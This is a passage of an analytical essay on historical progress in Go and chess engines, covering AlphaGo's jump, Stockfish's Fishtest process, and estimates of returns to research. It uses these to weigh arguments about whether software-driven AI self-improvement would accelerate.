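The effect of Monte Carlo tree search on Go programs is the hardest to measure because the method arrived in 2006, in a gap between good records. The handicap matches against trainees had ended in 2000, programs only began to get reliable ratings on public servers around 2005, and most figures for earlier years are informed guesses. Grace's charts show Go programs improving by roughly one stone a year both before and after the gap.

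MoGo's games against GNU Go, a program of the older kind, give a rough idea of the size of the jump. MoGo needed a million playouts per game to match GNU Go. With eight million, its score implied a lead of 288 Elo, or three to four years of progress at the 84 Elo a year that Thompson and colleagues measured. GNU Go was not necessarily the best of the older programs, so the true jump may have been smaller.

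The new method, Monte Carlo tree search, let programmers use more hardware to get better play. The cost of hardware used for Go peaked twice, first in 2008, when MoGo's creators ran the method on supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo.

AlphaGo is the strongest candidate for a real discontinuity in any of these games. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a well-known statement of that view, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AlphaGo contained only a little innovation yet "broke trends on Go performance". AI Impacts has not judged the case, because Go is not among the 38 trends it examined. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' list of promising research, which includes Go as a particularly important case to check "as a discontinuity in Elo rating achievable, adjusted for hardware".

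In 2015, AlphaGo on a single machine lost one of its roughly 500 games against other programs. That implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo, though with a single loss, any lead above about 780 is plausible. The earlier sections of AlphaGo's record give no rating for the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against that version, which implies a lead of 363 Elo and puts the Ke Jie version at about 4,820.

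Converting these gains into years of progress depends on how many rating points a stone is worth. On the European Go Federation's scale, which Thompson and colleagues used, each amateur rank covers 100 points, so 84 points a year is close to Grace's one stone a year. But Rémi Coulom's estimate of the gap between the best programs and professionals implies over 200 points per stone, so if progress had continued at a stone a year, it would have added about 200 Elo a year at that level. The table shows the discontinuity at each rate.

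| Step | Elo | Years since last step | Discontinuity at 84 Elo a year | Discontinuity at 200 Elo a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier programs to AlphaGo on one machine | about 1,080 | about 1 | 12 years | 4 years |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 0.4 | 7 years | 3 years |
| AlphaGo Lee to the version that beat Ke Jie | about 1,080 | 1.2 | 12 years | 4 years |
| That version to AlphaGo Zero | 363 | 0.4 | 4 years | 1 year |

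Two of the steps are substantial by AI Impacts' criterion if the trend was 84 Elo a year, but none is if it was 200, which is probably closer to the truth. Together with the 250 Elo that AlphaGo gained by moving from one machine to a cluster, however, the steps add up to nearly 3,400 Elo in about three years. Even at 200 Elo a year, that is 17 years of progress, which put Go programs 14 years ahead of the trend. Matches between versions of one program exaggerate progress, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, Go seems to have had several years of much faster progress rather than one enormous jump.

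Hardware may account for some of this gain. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that the machines in its data vary enormously. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, and less than a year later AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against the European champion. The regression for Go predicts that 600 times the compute would add about 680 Elo, but the cluster added only 250 Elo to the single-machine version of AlphaGo, which was already far ahead of other programs.

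The later gains depended even less on the hardware used during play. AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's AI chips, down from 48 for AlphaGo Lee. Changes to the network's design alone were worth about 1,200 Elo. Training AlphaGo also took a great deal of compute, which a comparison of playing hardware leaves out.

Greater effort may also explain part of the jump. In 2013, Grace noted that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a company owned by Google. It broke a trend set by small teams, and nobody knows how far a team with DeepMind's resources could have got with the older methods.

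### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. The period starts in 1957 with Bernstein's program, rated about 800 according to a chart with no stated source. It ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was at 2851. The average gain over the period was 43 Elo a year.

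AI Impacts does not use Deep Blue's victory as the end point because winning one short match doesn't establish a higher rating. Ending at that match would shorten the crossing to 40 years. The later date that AI Impacts uses is also uncertain, because the SSDF's rating scale may not match the human scale. At 50 Elo a year, an error of 100 points would move that date by two years.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner level to the level of the best human players. They were already better than beginners by 1987, but the date they passed that level is unknown. Grace ends the range in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero beat another version of AlphaGo in 89 of 100 games. She reasons that if that other version could have won more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero would have been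 the favourite against him.

Shogi has no comparable count. The first shogi programs date from the mid-1970s, and in 2017 the engine Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in the game. That suggests it took about 40 years to go from the first programs to beating a titleholder, including any time the early programs spent below beginner level.

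Engines took a long time to cross the range of human ratings, but the final stretch went quickly because the strongest players occupy only a small part of that range. At 50 Elo a year, a chess engine needs about 40 years to go from 800 to the champion's level of about 2800, and for the first 36 it is too weak to challenge the best players. Going from a strong grandmaster's 2650 to 2850 takes only four years.

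The change is even sharper over a long match. Suppose an engine plays the world champion over 24 games and half of them are draws. If the engine is 70 Elo weaker, its expected score is 40 per cent, but it has only about a 7 per cent chance of winning the match. If it is 70 Elo stronger, its chance is about 93 per cent. An engine improving at a constant rate of 50 Elo a year goes from 70 Elo weaker to 70 Elo stronger in less than three years.

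After engines overtook the best human players, the same steady trend soon left humans with almost no chance. Rybka's 51-point lead in 2006 gave Kasparov an expected score of 43 per cent. By July 2020 the best engine on the SSDF list was rated 3558, while the highest human rating ever was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A player with Carlsen's rating would expect to score about 2 per cent against that engine. Engines gained an average of 47 Elo a year between 2006 and 2020, slightly less than before 2007.

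In Go, the final stretch was faster because ratings began to rise faster. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. By March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, it had gained almost 600 Elo. At the pace of chess engines, that gain would have taken 12 years.

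## How much research it takes to improve a chess engine

Rating lists show how fast engines improved, but not how much work it took. Stockfish is the best engine for studying this because its developers test most of their changes on one system, Fishtest, which keeps a public record of the tests. Economists have a method for comparing records of effort and results. This method estimates r, the long-run percentage gain in software efficiency from one per cent more research.

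### How Fishtest works

A developer writes a patch, usually a small change to Stockfish's code, and submits it to Fishtest, the project's testing system. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, volunteers lend their processors by installing a program that downloads the current and patched engines, plays them against each other in the background and uploads the results. By 2023 the Stockfish project had improved Fishtest enough to run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

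Under the rules in Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, most patches face two tests. The first uses games at 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds per move. Patches that pass it move on to games at 60 seconds plus 0.6. Neither test has a fixed number of games. As results come in, Fishtest keeps recalculating

$$\text{LLR} = \ln\frac{P(\text{results if the patch gains } g_1)}{P(\text{results if the patch gains } g_0)}$$

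where $g_1$ is a worthwhile gain and $g_0$ is one too small to bother with. The patch passes if this number reaches 2.94, when the results are 19 times as likely under the larger gain, and fails if it reaches −2.94. With these limits, a patch that really gains only $g_0$ passes about 5 per cent of the time, and a patch that gains $g_1$ fails about as often. A clearly good or bad patch finishes quickly, while one between the two values can take hundreds of thousands of games.

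The short test sets $g_0$ at 0 and $g_1$ at 2, and the long one sets them at 0.5 and 2.5. The units are normalized Elo, which measures a lead relative to the random variation in the results. This differs from the normalized game-pair Elo that the developers use to compare versions. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the tests use normalized Elo because their expected length then depends only on the two limits, not on the draw rate or the openings.

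A worthless patch has at most about a 1 in 400 chance of passing both tests. Developers can retry a failed idea with small variations, but Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* sets a limit of four or five tries, because each retry is another chance for a bad patch to pass by luck. Reviewers may also reject a patch that passes, particularly if it adds a lot of code for a small benefit.

### What a few Elo cost

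For Stockfish 15, released in April 2022, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. Volunteers' computers had played roughly a billion test games in the previous year, and the new version was 36 Elo stronger than version 14, released nine and a half months earlier. At that rate of testing, each change tested took about 60,000 games and each Elo point gained took about 22 million.

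A single patch can take far more testing. In February 2026 a small speed-up needed 262,880 games to pass its short test, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026). The patched engine won 632 more games than it lost, a lead of 0.8 Elo. Each game takes one core about half a minute, so the whole test would have taken a single core about three months.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports tests of a new neural network. After about 289,000 games in one test, the network led by 0.4 Elo, too small a lead to show a gain but enough to rule out a meaningful loss. It then passed two tests with very long time controls, which took another 211,000 games, with leads of 1.0 and 1.7 Elo.

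These small gains still add up. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more that September. Versions 17 and 19 came out about two years apart, so the gain was at most about 45 Elo a year, compared with an average of 79 a year in the developers' tests between versions 3 and 13. Progress has slowed when measured in Elo. Whether research has become less productive depends on how much of it the developers did and how we measure the results.

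### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who ran the Hex experiments) proposed an equation for how research turns into better technology:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

For a chess engine, $A$ is software efficiency, and each new version multiplies it by that version's compute-equivalent gain. The left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$, $E$ is research effort, and $\theta$ sets the overall pace.

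The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much the pace of research rises when more people or machines work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. It is often lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves, with 0 meaning that it gets no harder.

Suppose that effort grows at a steady rate $g_E$ and that the growth of efficiency has settled at a steady rate $g_A$. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be too. That is possible only if the growing effort exactly cancels the growing difficulty:

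$$\lambda g_E = \beta g_A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is r. If r is 0.5, effort has to grow by 10 per cent a year to keep efficiency growing by 5 per cent.

### When software does its own research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the equation to an AI system that does all the research on its own software. Let $A$ be the amount of research the system gets done with each unit of compute, and let $c$ be the compute available, which stays fixed. Research effort is then

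$$E = cA$$

because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Only $A$ varies on the right-hand side. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which is the same as $r$ being above 1, and falls if $r$ is below 1.

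Each doubling of $A$ gives the system twice the research effort, which multiplies the pace of improvement by $2^{\lambda}$, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by $2^{\beta}$. The next doubling therefore takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

To see where this leads, write $m$ for $\lambda-\beta$ and $g_0$ for the growth rate at the start, and set $A$ to 1 at that point. Solving the equation gives

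$$A(t) = (1 - m g_0 t)^{-1/m}$$

If $m$ is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero and $A$ becomes infinite at time $1/(m g_0)$, so something would have to stop the growth before then. If $m$ is negative, $A$ still rises without limit, but as a power of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If $m$ is zero, growth is exponential.

r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. A system with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ has the same r as one with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the last in the first system and only 7 per cent less in the second.

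### The estimate for Stockfish

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the Jones equation to Stockfish's history. They measured effort by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day, and efficiency by 255 data points from the developers' regression tests, in which new versions play a fixed older release. They converted the Elo gains into compute savings. Regression tests are a better source than the summed gains from individual patches, which overstate progress because patches that pass are more likely than others to have been lucky, and some do well only with the openings used in the test.

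| | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 0.392 | 0.079 | twice the tests per day speeds progress by 31% |
| $\beta$ | 0.476 | 0.066 | a doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 28% |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | 1% more tests raises efficiency by 0.825% in the long run |

With these values, the number of tests per day has to grow 2.3-fold with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace of improvement steady. If software with the same exponents did its own research on fixed hardware, each doubling would take 6 per cent longer than the last, so growth would slow slightly. The standard error leaves about a 12 per cent chance that r is above 1, if the errors follow a normal distribution and the model is right.

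A simpler method gives a very different r of 2.4, by dividing the 55 per cent annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23 per cent annual growth in the number of tests. This is valid only if both growth rates have been steady for a long time, but the fitted equation implies that efficiency growth slowed sharply. Between versions 3 and 13, Stockfish gained 631 Elo in the developers' tests, which is an 82-fold increase in efficiency by the conversion Erdil and colleagues use. According to the fitted exponents, that should have made progress about 8 times as hard, while eight years of growth in testing would only have doubled the pace, so the rate of improvement would have fallen to roughly a quarter of its starting value. The simple method counts the fast early progress as a normal return on effort, although under the fitted equation it was a temporary benefit of starting with a weaker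 engine.

The data give some evidence that testing matters. A model in which progress does not depend on the number of tests fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the rest, the actual results were about 16 times as likely under the model with testing as under the one without. They chose that split so that the first part included the 2020 jump from NNUE, because neither model could have predicted such a jump from data without one. By comparison, 66 years of data on researchers and productivity in the whole US economy did not show a significant effect of research effort (p = 0.13).

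### What a doubling of compute is worth

The value of r depends heavily on how Elo is converted into compute. Erdil and colleagues assume that a version with a lead of $D$ Elo is

$$e^{D/142.987}$$

times as efficient. The constant matches the 1.43 Elo that *Useful data* gives for a 1 per cent speed-up in 60-second games. Using it for large gains means assuming that every doubling of compute is worth $142.987 \times \ln 2 = 99$ Elo, however strong the engine already is. Stockfish 19's 44 Elo, for instance, would make it 1.36 times as efficient as version 18.

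But Elo per doubling varies a great deal. Suppose a doubling is worth only half as much, about 50 Elo. Each Elo gain then equals twice as many doublings of compute, so the true efficiency, $B$, is the square of $A$. Its growth rate is twice as high:

$$\frac{1}{B}\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{2}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = 2\theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda} = 2\theta B^{-\beta/2}E^{\lambda}$$

This is the Jones equation with the same $\lambda$ but half the $\beta$, so r doubles to 1.65 and its standard error to 0.30. Erdil and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it follows from their equation. The table gives the results for other values of a doubling.

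| Elo per doubling | Where the figure comes from | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if software did its own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 1% speed-ups in 10-second games | 0.56 | 24% longer |
| 99 | 1% speed-ups in 60-second games (used in the fit) | 0.83 | 6% longer |
| 73 | from 60 to 480 seconds a side | 1.12 | 3% shorter |
| 50 | half the value used in the fit | 1.65 | 10% shorter |

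The estimate of r crosses 1 at 82 Elo per doubling. Measured values for Stockfish lie on both sides of 82, so the fit doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

Weaker returns to compute make self-improvement look more likely, because when extra compute adds little strength, it takes a lot of compute to match a given software improvement. It makes sense to measure software improvements in compute here because the argument about self-improving AI depends on how much compute better software frees up to run more researchers.

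Time-odds matches measure the savings directly, and their results differ from the formula's. Between Stockfish 3 and 13, the measured factor was 32, while the formula gives 82 using the developers' ratings or 14 using the CCRL's. Between versions 14 and 17, the factor was about 6 in fast games and an estimated 16 in slower ones, while the formula gives 2 to 3 for both.

By these direct measurements, Stockfish's efficiency doubled about every 19 months between versions 3 and 13. Between versions 14 and 17 it doubled about every 15 months in fast games and every 10 months in slower ones. Progress measured in compute doesn't seem to have slowed, even though progress in Elo did. If efficiency grew steadily while testing grew by 23 per cent a year, dividing the growth rates would be appropriate after all, and would give an r of about 1.9 for the earlier period. This figure is rough because it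 rests on two comparisons by different testers at different levels of play, and part of the gain in the later one comes from better adaptation to long searches.

Other measures of efficiency give still larger numbers. Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a search depth of 49. But Stockfish 17 achieves much of that saving by skipping moves, so the ratio greatly exaggerates the gain in playing strength per node.

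### Tests as a measure of research

The same algebra applies to effort. If true effort grew faster than the number of tests, the estimate of r is too high. For example, if the number of tests grew by 23 per cent a year but effort grew by 35 per cent, r would fall from 0.825 to about 0.55.

The number of tests probably leaves out some of the effort, for several reasons. The first is that tests vary in size. The number of games needed to detect a gain rises with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends testing for gains of 10 Elo in most engines, 5 in the top 200 and 3 in the top 30, while Stockfish's short test is set to detect 2. Detecting a gain of 2 Elo takes about 25 times as many games as detecting a gain of 10, but either is recorded as one test.

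Some important work also happens outside Fishtest, including the shogi research behind NNUE and Leela Chess Zero's part in producing Stockfish's training data. The training sets contained over 100 billion positions for Stockfish 18 and hundreds of billions for Stockfish 19. Counting tests leaves out the compute used to produce those data and the hours programmers spent thinking of ideas. Erdil and colleagues similarly warn that it is unclear whether the right measure for chess is the effort on the leading engines or all research on game-playing programs. The narrower measure can grow much faster in a young field.

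The direction of causation is also uncertain. More testing may lead to progress, but developers may also submit more tests when a new idea looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes the amount of research without affecting progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but found none that was both credible and well recorded. They say the resulting error could go in either direction.

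The estimate is also hard to apply to AI that does its own research. Epoch AI's model assumes that progress comes from thinking, and that better software allows more thinking with the same compute. Fishtest, however, records experiments, and a more efficient Stockfish doesn't increase the number completed per day, because the time limits for each game stay the same. If AI research similarly depends on experiments that take a fixed amount of compute, better software would add less research effort than $E = cA$ assumes, and growth might not accelerate even if r were above 1.

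### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software, using much poorer data. For each kind, they had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started from a deliberately vague prior for r, with a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that single observation.

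| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) is entirely above 1. That estimate also has the weakest basis. Its doubling time combines a finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in speed every two years. The number of authors grew by only about 8 per cent a year, so even this moderate rate of progress implies a very high return.

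In the first two rows, the computer vision figure is about the compute needed to train a network, and the reinforcement learning figure is about the experience a program needs to learn a task. Neither measures a reduction in the compute needed to run a finished system, so an r above 1 does not mean quite the same thing as in the other rows.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best, and treats the estimate as weak evidence against software-only acceleration. That seems reasonable if we accept 99 Elo per doubling. But a different conversion could easily move r across the threshold, so better data on one engine don't settle the question. Stockfish's returns do look high compared with those for the whole US economy, for which Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25.

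### What AI contributes now

AI systems have begun to do some of this research themselves, and can already write a strong engine from known techniques. In June 2026 Hogarth released *Sable 1.6*, an engine that Anthropic's model Claude had coded under his direction in about a week. Its neural network learned from self-play games on his PC in four rounds, with each new network labelling the training data for the next. He estimated the engine's strength at about 3200 on the CCRL blitz scale, based on 640 games against four rated engines. Another forum member entered it in a tournament, where it finished about 460 Elo behind Stockfish 18.

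Hogarth still made the design decisions, ran the training and tested the engine, while Claude wrote the code, compiled it and checked it in short games. The search methods he lists were all standard. Sable therefore shows how easily a person with an AI model can now repeat decades of published research, which is much easier than improving the best engine.

Improving Stockfish itself proved harder. Matovic's *YATT* quotes posts from the summer of 2025 by a programmer who used language models to generate patches. Scripts tested the patches on a separate system, and he submitted the successful ones to Fishtest by hand. Of roughly 500 patches, a few passed the short test, but at first none passed the long one. One patch passed it about two weeks later. Stockfish's developers had kept about 1 in 65 of the changes they tested for version 15, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, since Stockfish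 was stronger by 2025 and the programmer filtered his patches differently. The models he used are also well over a year old.

Patches written by a better language model would still need test games. If a typical patch takes 60,000 games to test, 500 patches take 30 million. Fishtest's volunteers supply a limited number of processors, and according to the contributors' guide, running too many tests at once makes them slow each other down. When the processors are already busy, AI-written patches speed up Stockfish's progress only if they succeed more often, or strengthen the engine more, than the patches they displace.

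## What the records imply for AI that improves itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. People on both sides of that argument have used chess engines as evidence.

### The chess graph as an argument against an explosion

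In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used a chess graph against Good in a series of posts for Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The best engines' Elo ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, Felten argued, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its skill as a designer. In his model, intelligence $I$ improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

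$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\log I$$

Over a long time $T$, intelligence then grows roughly as $T\log T$, barely faster than a straight line.

The chess record supports only part of this model. In the Jones equation's terms, Felten makes research output logarithmic and sets $\beta$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year, so going from 100 to 101 takes as long as going from 1 to 2. Stockfish's developers did much better than that, and Erdil and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at only 0.48.

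The conclusion also depends on what $I$ measures. Suppose it is a scale like Elo, on which every doubling of compute adds about the same amount. The same equation then describes slow acceleration. A rating that grows as $T\log T$ rises slightly faster each year, so each doubling of equivalent compute takes a little less time than the last.

Some of Felten's readers raised a similar objection, that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in quality. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) concedes that the exponential of an Elo rating, which Felten calls "ExpElo", makes identical predictions and would have grown exponentially. Felten still prefers Elo as the natural measure, because chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 Elo points wide. One commenter replied that games only rank players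 by strength, so any numbers assigned to that ranking are arbitrary.

The useful question for self-improvement is how much more research a system can do after it improves. Chess officials' choice of scale has no bearing on the answer, so neither convention settles it.

Felten also predicted that chess ratings would flatten within a few years on either scale. He estimated perfect play at about 3600, AlphaZero at about 3500 and the historical gain at 50 points a year. Stockfish has gained about 350 Elo on one independent rating list since the version that AlphaZero played against.

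An earlier post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, says that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, writing that almost every measure of human output had grown that fast over the long run, and that population growth had risen from 0.001 to 1 per cent a year. In simple growth models, more people produce more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. Christiano expected such growth to hit limits eventually, but thought it an open question whether it already had.

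### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the causes of the trend

Five years before Felten, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the chess evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In the sceptical case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back. He accepts that an unchanging chess program fits this pattern, since it gains a roughly constant amount of Elo each time its compute is multiplied by the same factor. But he also lists records that don't fit it. For example, Intel put exponentially more research into its chips, and their computing power doubled faster than the investment did.

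He also argues that chess software had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. His figures are 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second for Deep Blue, rated about 2700, and 2.4 billion for a home computer running Deep Rybka 3, rated 3202. The comparison is poor because the first figure leaves out the special chess chips that did most of Deep Blue's searching, and the second is just the clock speed of the home computer's processor.

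Yudkowsky concludes that no single law of returns covers all these cases, and that picking the historical curve that best matches one's own view of AI proves nothing. He would rather have a causal model of how chess programs improve with computing power and programmers' time. The Jones equation is a simple model of this kind, and Erdil and colleagues later fitted it to Stockfish.

A causal model matters because a trend over time depends on who is doing the work. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then start running on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4½, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that faster engineers should break the old trend. He doesn't offer it as a forecast, since each step might get harder and physical limits would intervene.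 By the same reasoning, a linear rise in engine ratings produced by human programmers can't show what would happen if the programmers sped up.

The economist Robin Hanson drew a more sceptical lesson from similar data. Katja Grace's 2013 survey had found that software contributed about as much as hardware to progress in chess and Go. *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, a post by MIRI, which published both Grace and Yudkowsky, describes Hanson's reaction to an early draft. He found it a strange coincidence that hardware and software, two very different industries, should improve at similar rates. He thought the best explanation was that programmers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster hardware to explore them. If so, software progress would follow hardware progress, and an AI that rewrote its software on fixed hardware would soon find few further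 improvements.

Hanson's theory predicts that algorithms for a single processor core should improve more slowly once single cores stop getting much faster. Chess engines don't fit that prediction well, since the software gain from Fruit to the Stockfish of 2020 far exceeded the gain in single-core speed. But the hardware available for testing also grew, so the record is compatible with a version of the theory in which software progress depends on the compute available for experiments. A direct test would be to hold the number of testing cores fixed for several years and see whether Stockfish's progress slowed.

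### Christiano's case for studying engines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano says he chose chess for its long history and its clear, consistent measure of performance, without claiming that it was the best guide to future AI. A commenter called this choice selection bias, arguing that a long history implies slow progress and that consistent performance implies nobody made a breakthrough. The commenter added that in other problems, a single paper had cut the compute required by 20 orders of magnitude.

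Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases in problems people already cared about, because the breakthroughs usually came before a problem mattered. He was willing to pay for similar studies of factoring and other problems. He also thought machine learning was itself "a slow accumulation of little tricks", which made chess a reasonable comparison. Image recognition would have been closer to modern AI, but researchers kept moving on to harder tasks, so no single measure covers its whole history.

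If people study chess because its record is smooth, that smoothness is poor evidence that AI in general will progress smoothly. Go is a useful check because it has the same kind of rating scale and a similarly long history, and its programs ended up about 14 years ahead of their old trend after AlphaGo. Choosing chess for its smoothness is less likely to bias the estimate of r, because a smooth record can come from high or low returns to research.

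### Two ways for better software to produce more research

The Jones equation makes the disagreement over logarithms precise. It gives the growth rate of software efficiency $A$ as $\theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where $E$ is research effort. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, the outcome depends on how $E$ rises with $A$.

In Epoch AI's model, research output is proportional to effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency), so growth accelerates when r is above 1. If output instead rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Elo roughly does, every doubling of $A$ adds only a fixed amount to $E$.

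The table compares these two cases for $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, so r is 1.5. The first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and research output starts at 1. In the logarithmic case, each doubling adds 1 to output. For simplicity, effort and difficulty change only at the end of each doubling.

| Doubling of efficiency | Output if proportional to compute | Months taken | Output if logarithmic | Months taken |
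|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 12.0 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 2 | 10.4 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 4 | 9.1 | 3 | 10.8 |
| 4th | 8 | 7.9 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 6th | 32 | 6.0 | 6 | 16.4 |
| 10th | 512 | 3.4 | 10 | 36.6 |

In the logarithmic case, growth speeds up once and then slows for good. The slowdown eventually comes for any $\beta$ above zero, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any power of $A$. Growth would keep accelerating only if $\beta$ were zero, so that progress never got harder.

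The brief speed-up comes from a generous starting point. If the initial output were already worth ten doublings, the second doubling would take 25 per cent longer than the first. With the exponents fitted to Stockfish, growth slows whether output is proportional to compute or logarithmic in it, but the tenth doubling takes about 20 months in the first case and 95 months in the second.

An obvious weakness of the logarithmic case is that Elo describes what one player gains from thinking longer about one move. If AI researchers cost half as much to run, a developer can put twice as many of them to work on different problems. Some of that work will be duplicated, but $\lambda$ already allows for that, and output would be logarithmic only if extra copies were almost useless.

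An intermediate case, in which output grows as $A^q$, may be more realistic. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to $A^{q\lambda-\beta}$, so growth accelerates only if $q$ times $r$ is above 1. A rough estimate of $q$ could start from the guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that ten times the effective compute could provide three times as many AI researchers, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better on the scale of human professionals. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams.

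The extra copies and speed alone multiply output by 3.75, which makes $q$ about 0.57, so $r$ would have to exceed 1.74. For output to rise tenfold, the gain in quality would have to multiply it by a further 2.7, which means each standard deviation would have to make a researcher about 2.3 times as productive.

That is plausible if the best researchers achieve far more than average ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that replacing every median employee with one as good as the best would speed up AI progress sixfold. Redwood Research puts a similar gap at about three standard deviations. Together, these estimates imply that each standard deviation multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.8, and research output by more than that if $\lambda$ is below 1. Research output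 can therefore rise as a power of compute even when a measure of ability rises only with the logarithm of compute. The odds of winning a game rise in the same way when each doubling of compute adds a constant number of Elo points.

### What would show which case is right

Controlled experiments could measure this directly. A laboratory could give AI systems a research problem and a fixed budget for experiments, then vary the number of copies of one model. It could also compare model generations, with the number of copies held fixed, to measure how much quality adds. If each doubling of effective compute multiplied the rate of useful discoveries by the same factor, output would be a power of compute. If each doubling added the same number of discoveries, output would be logarithmic in compute.

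*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its rough estimate from existing data is that AI progress would accelerate without more human researchers or compute if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use, and that it has been rising.

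A rising percentage contradicts the logarithmic case, in which each point adds a fixed amount of research output, so the percentage gain per point falls as models improve. But the 9 per cent is a rough estimate, and engineers can misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

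### Where chess differs from AI research

Better play by Stockfish does not help its programmers write the next version. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration shows what is missing. They add up two effects of a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency on the absolute rate of improvement:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{through AI's research ability}} > 1$$

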